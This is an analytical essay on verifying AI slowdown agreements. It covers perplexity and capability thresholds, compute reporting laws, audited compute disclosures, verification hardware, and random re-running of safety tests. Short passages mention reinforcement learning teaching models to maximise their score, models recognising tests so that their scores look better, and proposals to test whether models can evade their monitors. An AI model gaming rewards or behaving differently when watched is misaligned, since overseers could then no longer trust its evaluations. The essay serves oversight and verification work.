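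Outcomes are closest to what people worry about, but a single test rarely measures them well for long. On MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test for language models, the best score in 2020 was 43.9%. By 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, and the newsletter Understanding AI estimates that the practical maximum is about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A limit defined by an MMLU score would soon have been useless. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this problem by combining many tests into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. On the resulting Epoch Capabilities Index, only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

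Outcomes also come late. A lab often finds out what a model can do only after building it, and by then the model may already be past the limit.

### The perplexity proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that perplexity avoids both problems, because a lab can measure it during pretraining and it doesn't go out of date.

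A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Researchers give it text it has never seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Its log-perplexity over N tokens, also called its pretraining loss, is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 50%, 25% and 25%. The four terms are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or 2.83, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

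GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had one of about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

These look like small steps, but Pachocki writes that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. This is his main reason for a limit on perplexity, because labs can only write tests for dangers they have already thought of. He also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

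He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI in some concrete way. One example would be finding a successor to the systems that look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date, so the rule is unfinished and nothing yet triggers it.

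Labs also can't currently compare their scores, because each uses its own test text. If a model gives the right token a probability of 80% in easy passages, such as repetitive computer code, and 30% in hard ones (both geometric means), its log-perplexity is 0.71 on a text that is half easy and 0.96 on one that is a quarter easy. That difference is about as large as all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-3.5 to the model that did the mathematics. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, which rivals can't use to test their models.

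How a lab divides text into tokens matters too. If one model treats "unlikely" as a single token and gives it 25%, that token adds 1.39 to the sum. Another model might split the word into "un" and "likely" and give each part 50%. It predicts the whole word equally well, but its average over the two tokens is 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and an outside body could test every lab's models on the same secret text. For now, as Faisal reports, the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves are comparable but their heights are not.

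### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss covers only pretraining. Labs then train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. This can make the model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical limit.

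| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Would a loss limit of 0.89 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. If Anthropic's version of the index uses the same scale as Epoch's, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to more than four doublings in the length of task a model can handle. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with a mediocre loss may be just as capable.

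His other objections are that labs could respond to a limit by manipulating the number or by relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic's automated checks have found less misalignment in its larger pretrained models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). A limit that pushed labs towards small models with heavy reinforcement learning might therefore make the models less safe. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which could make the scores look better than they should. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) raises another of Anthropic's points, that labs held at a limit could spend the time finding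 better ways to train.

Pachocki had already conceded much of this. He notes that perplexity is hard to compare across labs, has no direct link to a task people care about, and doesn't count advances made after pretraining. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will mean larger gains in ability. Limits spaced evenly along the scale would therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

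This is why OpenAI's statement of 30 November said perplexity should be used "alongside other evaluations". OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and said that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, since more capable ones have been harder to monitor. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a METR researcher who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

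Both companies therefore want more than one measure, but they differ over how much weight to give perplexity. The evidence favours Kaplan. thezvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even as its models improved enormously. But pretraining has been advancing quickly again since then, so limits that leave out perplexity would miss an important source of progress.

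### Why several measures work better than one

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Pretraining loss has tracked capability fairly well partly because labs were trying to build better models and had no reason to separate the two. Under a limit, a lab close to the line would want its raw model to look like a poor predictor. It could leave much of the material that resembles the test text out of pretraining and teach it afterwards, when nobody was measuring loss. Keeping the test text secret wouldn't prevent this if the lab could guess what kind of text it was.

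The testing rule has the same weakness. Once rivals watch the number of tests a lab completes, the lab has a reason to complete each one as quickly as possible. The minimum of ten working days is meant to reduce the benefit of rushing.

Adding a second measure makes this kind of evasion harder. Suppose the labs agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89 or a capability score of 145, whichever came first. This limit would cover o3 as well as GPT-4.5, and a lab would gain much less by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If the duty applied only to models that passed both marks, it would cover neither model, and a lab could avoid it by gaming whichever measure was easier.

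The measures should also fail for different reasons. If a lab has a 50% chance of fooling each of three measures, and the chances are independent, it will fool all three about 12% of the time. But if one trick works on all of them, three measures are no better than one. A model that recognises tests might behave well on every behavioural test, but this would not change its pretraining loss or the compute used to train it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* takes a similar approach to safety, combining fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

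Kaplan proposes a package of measures instead of a single loss limit. As Faisal summarises it, labs would track a capability index after all training is complete, test directly whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded auditors would check the figures for models that outsiders can't use.

The drawback is more false alarms. If each of three independent measures wrongly flags a model 5% of the time, at least one of them will do so about 14% of the time. Labs would be reluctant to accept that rate if every flag stopped a training run.

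## Checking reports of compute

The European Union, California and the US federal government have all written rules that take effect when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. At present, only the European rules require the developer to report how much it used.

### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developer of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The notice must estimate the compute and explain how the developer calculated it.

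Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can work out the estimate from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the training run in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average fraction of that speed the chips reached. The Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. A lab that ran 50,000 of them for 70 days at an average of 40% of peak speed would have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

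The developer can also start from the model. For some large language models of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training. One trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens also give 1.2 × 10²⁶. An auditor with both sets of numbers could compare them. If the lab said the same run had taken 100 days, the hardware formula would give 1.7 × 10²⁶, and the auditor would want to know what the chips had been doing for the other 30 days.

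The estimate covers one model and leaves out much of what a lab does with its chips. The European Commission wants developers to count the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate artificial training data. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But it need not count safety evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments, or the training of a larger model from which the new one learned. The Commission also allows an error of 30%, so a lab that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have performed 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold.

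These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Recent amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, but did not postpone these duties. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another for more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set was about compute. The Commission must protect companies'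 trade secrets, so rivals will not see the estimates.

California's law, SB 53, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that number only determines which models and developers the law covers. A developer must publish a new frontier model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, and one with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its risk assessments, but neither has to publish the compute. If the figures in Anthropic's December disclosure include everything the law counts, most of its 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold and outside the reporting duty, which outsiders could not have known before the disclosure. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider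 whether anyone besides the developer can check who falls under them.

SB 53 remains in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the administration had tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but that none of these is a statute. The FRONTIER Act could limit state laws by statute. Its original text would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but one of its sponsors now wants to let stronger state laws stand.

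No federal rule has replaced the reporting duty in President Biden's revoked 2023 order. The closest is an export rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The government may learn more from the rule about who is using American chips abroad, but the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States or require American labs to report what they do with their chips.

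### From logs to a published breakdown

A compute allocation disclosure would fill this gap, because it covers all of a company's compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that labs should regularly publish such disclosures and outside auditors should verify them. He writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants labs to begin pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

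Lifland's main argument is that nearly every agreement to slow down needs this kind of accounting, even one that doesn't mention compute. Suppose the labs agreed to wait some months before using a new model in their own research. To check this, an auditor would have to know that none of a lab's chips were running the model for that purpose, which would require an account of all the chips. Lifland describes his confidence in these arguments as medium. A week later, Dean and Larsen published a procedure.

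A lab would begin by logging every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it took, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also link to the code and data, and to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a job that served customers, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the lab later used the material in training. If a customer has forbidden the lab to keep its conversations, the log would have to omit the text.

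The company then converts its different chips into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent, which is the work one H100 could do. The choice of conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100s serving customers and 100,000 newer chips doing research. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes up 71% of the lab's compute. If the lab compares the chips by another standard, such as how fast they move data in and out of memory, and each newer chip counts as four, the share is 80%. Dean and Larsen therefore want each company to publish its conversion ratios.

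Next, people and AI systems sort the workloads into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute was idle. Idle compute includes spare chips on standby, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. This is hard to audit because an idle chip leaves no workload to examine.

Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a lab's compute breakdown. Capabilities research takes 64% of the compute, serving customers 19%, systems that watch for misuse 4% and other research 4%, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but the company trains on the outputs, so it counts towards capabilities, for a total of 66%. In a second example, where the lab is pacing, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

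The company might publish these figures every two weeks, together with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities research, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute. Such a sample is better at finding large errors than small ones. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one wrongly classified project about 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from a short description.

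Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute figures where misreporting can be punished. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, since large developers may not make materially false statements about how they comply with it. Later, companies would report the figures in financial disclosures or under a law with stronger penalties. This might not stop an executive determined to lie, and staff could mislead their leaders, but a chief executive who could be personally penalized has good reason to check the numbers before signing them.

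### Which research counts as capabilities research

The hardest step is classifying research, because much of it makes models both safer and more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps prevent accidents, and customers will also pay for it.

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support either. They say they can't give a crisp definition, but think the exact wording matters little as long as work outside the category can't improve capabilities much.

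The choice of rule can change a headline figure severalfold. For example, a lab might spend 44% of its compute on pure capabilities research, 4% on pure safety research and 12% on work that serves both. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, 4% of its compute goes to non-capabilities research. If the lab counts all work with a safety benefit as safety, it can report 16%. Both figures come from the same accurate logs, so a rival comparing two labs' safety shares needs to know which rule each lab used.

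Under a cap on capabilities research, the strict rule might lead a lab to drop safety work it would otherwise have done, because a project that advances both safety and capabilities would use up some of the lab's scarce allowance. A looser rule would protect that work but let a lab continue much of the research the cap was meant to slow. I doubt a better definition would remove this conflict, because these projects have both effects.

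AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests a way to avoid deciding which research counts as safety research. Labs would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A lab that did capabilities research with this compute would use up its own compute and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do so. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do no harm even if labs spent all of it on capabilities, and could later rise to 25%.

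Publishing the safety work might suit rivals well, since they could read it themselves. But a published result doesn't show how many chip-hours it took, so an auditor would still need the logs. Publication might also lead safety researchers to avoid experiments on the lab's best models, for fear of revealing how those models work. The proposal would let them ask auditors for permission to withhold more. It also mentions an alternative in which the work stays private and auditors estimate how much the lab could gain from any capabilities insights in it.

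### Misclassified compute and missing compute

Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking whether the lab used the compute the auditor can see in the way it claims, and checking whether the lab has any other compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem the same way for agreements between countries, into declared and undeclared uses.

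A report can be false because of misclassified compute, where the total is right but the breakdown is wrong, or missing compute, where the total leaves some out. Suppose a lab reports that it has one million H100-equivalents and uses 200,000 of them, or 20%, for capabilities research. If another 50,000 of the reported H100-equivalents were doing capabilities research under a different label, the true share would be 25%. If the reported breakdown were correct but the lab had 50,000 unreported H100-equivalents, all doing capabilities research, the true share would be about 24%.

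Misclassified and missing compute are errors of similar size, but an auditor needs different evidence to find them. To find misclassified compute, the auditor has to examine the workloads, including their code, data and sometimes models. To find missing compute, the auditor has to look beyond the lab's own logs, at chip purchases, leases and electricity bills. This is easier when the lab rents chips from a cloud company, because the cloud company keeps its own records of what it rented out.

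Auditors also have to rely on lab staff for access to all of this, and an auditor paid by the lab may be reluctant to press for it. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear inspections a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. A disclosure agreement could adopt the same rule. Without it, a lab could deny the auditor access and leave rivals with no finding either way.

### How nuclear inspectors look for missing material

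Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) face a similar accounting problem at plants that process plutonium or enriched uranium. Over a fixed period, they compare what should be in the plant with what they can measure there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins with 100 kg of material, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and ends with 115 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. This doesn't prove theft, because scales and chemical tests are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes, so the difference is almost never exactly zero. Inspectors therefore compare the difference with the measurement error. If the standard deviation of the error is 4 kg, a gap of 5 kg is unremarkable, but if it is 1 kg, the gap needs an explanation.

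Measurement error matters most at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and a large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kg a year. If inspectors drew up one balance a year with a standard error of 1%, that error would be 80 kg, or ten times the bomb quantity. With a false alarm rate of 5%, they would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 260 kg. So inspectors at such plants draw up balances far more often, and use seals and cameras to watch for anyone removing material.

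The same equation works for compute if chip-hours replace kilograms:

compute unaccounted for = chips × hours − logged chip-hours − idle chip-hours

Compute is harder to audit than plutonium for two reasons. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium figure can often weigh the material again, but an auditor who recounts chips can't tell how they were used in the past unless someone recorded it at the time. The compute needed to train a capable model also keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is set by physics, so an error in measuring compute that was tolerable one year may be too large the next.

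### What a 6% error could conceal

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. The 6% figure comes from reasoning, not from a trial audit.

Suppose a lab has a fleet of one million H100-equivalents. Six per cent of it is 60,000 chips. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform

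60,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations

This is nearly twice California's threshold and about 18 times the European one. The 60,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 49 days. Given what Anthropic disclosed about its 2026 models, a lab might be able to train a current commercial model with an amount of compute that falls within the margin of error.

| Undetected share of the fleet | Chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
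|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 49 days | 5 days |
| 3% | 30,000 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 98 days | 10 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 293 days | 29 days |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 years | 98 days |

To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations within a quarter, an audit of this fleet would need an error below about 3.3%. For 10²⁵ operations, the error would have to be below about 0.33%. Larger fleets require smaller errors. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a 2026 essay, puts Google's fleet at roughly three million H100-equivalents in late 2025. Six per cent of that is equivalent to 180,000 H100s, which could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a quarter.

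This worst case assumes that the whole error is deliberate and in one direction, and that the hidden chips can work together on a single training run. Compute left out through honest mistakes across thousands of small jobs couldn't be used to train a model. More frequent reports would give auditors more chances to notice hidden compute, but they wouldn't shrink the margin by themselves. In two weeks the 60,000 chips could perform about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, so their total would pass 10²⁶ by the fourth fortnightly report.

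A 6% error is much less damaging if the labs agree on shares of compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing reduces capabilities work from 66% of compute to 20%. If the error is six percentage points, the true share could be 26%, which is 30% more capabilities work than the lab reported. That is a serious breach, but rivals could still be confident that the lab had cut this work by more than half. With this much error, a disclosure can confirm a large slowdown but can't show that a lab hasn't trained a particular model.

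For this reason, an agreement that bans training above a fixed number of operations needs evidence beyond a disclosure. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 post about an agreement between the United States and China, raises a stronger objection. It predicts that checking only broad properties, such as total training operations or the split between training and serving customers, would not be enough to stop covert development. The post is about governments with intelligence services and large budgets. A company is less able to hide things, but the arithmetic above is the same for both.

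### Ways to check the chips themselves

Better evidence would have to come from the data centres. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), only a small number of companies have enough compute to build the most advanced models, so verifiers would have few companies to check. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others. The table includes these layers and two simpler measures, physical inspections and limits on how fast data can move between racks.

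| Method | What it can check | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | That the declared chips exist and stay where they are | Usable now | The size and layout of data centres |
| Security features in the chips | Which code, model and data a chip is running | Partly available; serious security problems remain | Code, data and models, if the protection fails |
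| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Designs exist; needs development and testing | Code, data and models, if the analysis leaks |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work adds up to the activity in the building | Research stage | Patterns of use; more if auditors re-run workloads |
| Limits on data speed | That chips can't join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Very little |
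| Whistleblower programmes | Any claim that staff know to be false | Usable now | Whatever the staff member reports |
| Interviews with staff | Any claim that staff know about | Usable now | Whatever the questions cover |
| National intelligence | Any claim, if agencies can find evidence | Long in use between states | Potentially anything, without the lab's consent |

Counting chips is the least technical option. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing security cameras. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a lab could spread its work over many small sites.

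Future chips could also report roughly where they are. A trusted server would send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 1,500 km away. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, which needs strong protection because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. The check wouldn't reveal what the chip was doing, which makes it easier for a lab to accept but limits what it can prove.

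The chips can also provide some evidence about the work they do. Confidential computing keeps outsiders from reading what a chip is processing, while letting the chip produce a signed statement of which software it loaded. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that without such tools, an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing. Some recent Nvidia chips already have the feature, and it can be used on a limited scale for work that isn't very sensitive. The most sensitive work would need heavy investment in security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) examines two approaches to confidential computing under pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be. Baker and colleagues warn that a buyer may not be able to trust the company that made the chip, and that owners may have to replace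 insecure chips.

Other proposals put the checking device outside the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate processor beside the AI chip, in a secure enclosure. This processor could log workloads and count operations across many chips. Scher and Thiergart thought companies could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

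*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a more recent design, from 2026. Devices on the network cables record what passes between the lab's servers. The records go to a separate, closely guarded computing environment, which re-runs some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results. This environment releases only answers in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand. A rival might learn, for example, that at least half of a lab's compute went to serving customers, without seeing any of their conversations. Both sides have to trust some analogue parts, which inspectors can examine, but neither has to trust any single digital component, because several machines repeat the calculations and check one another.

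Re-running the work is difficult. Two runs of the same model on the same text can give slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. Baker and colleagues therefore list controlling these variations among the problems that verifiers have to handle. Auditors also need a place to re-run the work that both the lab and its rivals consider secure, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Until such a place exists, the lab has to show its code and data to somebody.

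Power meters let an auditor check some of a lab's reported compute from outside, without reading any code. If a building's chips drew full power all week but the logs account for only four days of work, the auditor has found a discrepancy. Meters are less useful for telling one kind of work from another. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other uses if a government was trying to disguise the training, although temporary access to the code would help.

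A limit on data speed between racks can be checked without identifying what the chips are computing. A large training run needs chips in different racks to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips serving customers mostly send out text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests fitting devices to the cables between racks to verify that data moves at no more than about 100 kilobytes a second. The existing cables carry around 400 gigabytes a second, four million times as much.

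The low limit looks workable for text. The essay gives Google's output as 480 trillion tokens a month. Spread evenly over 30,000 racks of 100 H100-equivalents each, that is about 6,000 tokens a second per rack, or roughly 25 kilobytes at four bytes a token. The rack would have capacity to spare, though services that handle images or video would need much more. The limit would also prevent the lab from switching those racks back to training during a quiet week. It wouldn't show whether the text was going to customers or to the lab's own researchers.

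Staff can fill some of these gaps. Those who run a data centre know roughly what its chips are doing, and a lab that concealed 60,000 chips would need many employees to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the options that need the least preparation, although the value of both depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. California already gives some AI employees whistleblower protection, and from 2027 its attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly report on what they disclose.

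The technical methods are much less mature. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a cheater could probably get round both the chip-based and the external devices until much more work was done. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, re-running workloads, physical sensors and mathematical proofs that reveal nothing except whether a claim is true. Even some people who aren't sure that pacing is a good idea want governments to speed up this research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, list verification technology among the measures they think would be worth having either way.

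Most of this research is about rival governments, and American labs may not need to wait for it. The labs share a legal system, many of them rent chips from companies that keep separate records, and their employees can change jobs. Logs, chip counts, cloud records and staff interviews could probably confirm within a few months that a lab had moved a large part of its compute from research to customers. They would be less convincing as evidence that a lab had no hidden training run, which needs only a few per cent of the lab's chips.

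The labs would also have to decide which claims to check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, gives examples such as "this compute is only being used for inference" (running a model, not training it) and a claim that a model used inside the lab has passed certain tests. Amodo asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check several claims but others can check only one. The data-speed limit would suit a claim that certain racks are only serving text, but it wouldn't help show that a model had passed its tests. For that, an auditor would have to link the model on the chips to the one in the test records.

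## Checking that safety tests were done and reported honestly

The testing rule set out earlier requires a lab to file a dated record of each of its 20 tests, but a lab in a hurry could write the records without running the tests. Suppose a lab records that a model failed to help testers plan a biological attack. An auditor has to check that the lab ran the test, that it reported the result truthfully, and that the test shows what the lab says it shows, and each check needs different evidence.

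### What would settle each claim

Running a test leaves evidence. For example, a test with 2,000 questions produces 2,000 written answers, uses chip time that should appear in the lab's compute logs, and involves staff who can describe what they did. An auditor can check that all this evidence is consistent and matches the model's fingerprint in the filed record. A lab could forge any one piece, but it would struggle to forge a consistent set, especially if a cloud company or testing firm holds part of it.

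Repeating a safety test doesn't show whether the lab ever ran it. If a lab skipped the test, recorded a pass and happened to be right, the auditor's result would match the invented record.

Repeating a test or rescoring its raw answers gives an auditor much better evidence of whether the lab reported the result truthfully than the reported figure alone. Selective reporting of real results is harder to catch. If a model passes a test half the time, a lab that runs the test five times has about a 97% chance of getting at least one pass, and it can report only that run. To catch this, the auditor has to know how many attempts there were, so the lab would need to register each run before starting it.

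Auditors can also ask the lab directly. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR was relying on OpenAI's honesty, but a false answer to a precise question is harder to excuse than a vague sentence in a system card.

Whether a test supports a lab's conclusion is a scientific question, and an honest lab can get it wrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report covering AI systems that do AI research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's argument drew on a survey of how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had run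 the survey and reported the answers accurately would have missed these problems.

### Re-running tests at random

An auditor who can't repeat every test can repeat a random sample. Suppose a lab claims to have run 20 tests but made up five of the results. After the lab has filed its records, the auditor picks six tests at random and re-runs them. Assume for now that a re-run always exposes an invented result. The auditor then misses the fraud only if all six picks come from the 15 genuine tests. The first pick is genuine with probability 15/20, the next with probability 14/19, and so on:

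(15/20) × (14/19) × (13/18) × (12/17) × (11/16) × (10/15) ≈ 0.13

The chance of catching at least one invented result is therefore about 87%. In general, if F of N results are invented and the auditor re-runs n tests,

P = 1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example, P = 1 − 5,005/38,760.

| Invented results, out of 20 | Chance of catching at least one with 3 re-runs | With 6 re-runs | With 10 re-runs |
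|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 52% | 76% |
| 5 | 60% | 87% | 98% |

Checking a sample of results is unlikely to catch a lab that invents only one, though that one may matter most. But a lab that invented one result every quarter would have a 76% chance of being caught within a year.

A large enough penalty can make up for re-running only some of the tests. If the auditor re-runs six of 20, each invented result has a 30% chance of being found. Suppose inventing a result saves the lab an amount S and each one the auditor finds costs it D. Cheating then loses money on average when 0.3 × D is greater than S, which means D must be more than about 3.3 times S. This holds however many results the lab invents. A single fixed penalty for being caught works less well, because a lab that has already invented five results has little more to lose by inventing a sixth.

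Checking a few tests at every lab is also better than checking every test at one. Suppose each of the five labs reports 20 tests a quarter, one lab has invented five of its results, and the auditor can repeat 20 tests a quarter in total. Repeating all 20 tests at one randomly chosen lab gives a 20% chance of catching the cheating lab. Repeating four randomly chosen tests at each lab gives a 72% chance.

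In practice, re-running tests won't expose every invented result, because a lab that knows its model well can guess what a test would have found. If each re-run exposes an invented result only 80% of the time, the 87% in the first example falls to 78%. An honest lab's results will also sometimes differ from the re-run, since a model's answers vary by chance, so the auditor has to repeat a test enough times to tell a false report from chance variation. The lab must also keep the exact version of the model it tested.

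Outside testers rarely get enough time to do all this. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut down its plans to fit, then got four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

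### What pollution and tax audits have taught

Economists have studied auditing in other industries for much longer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

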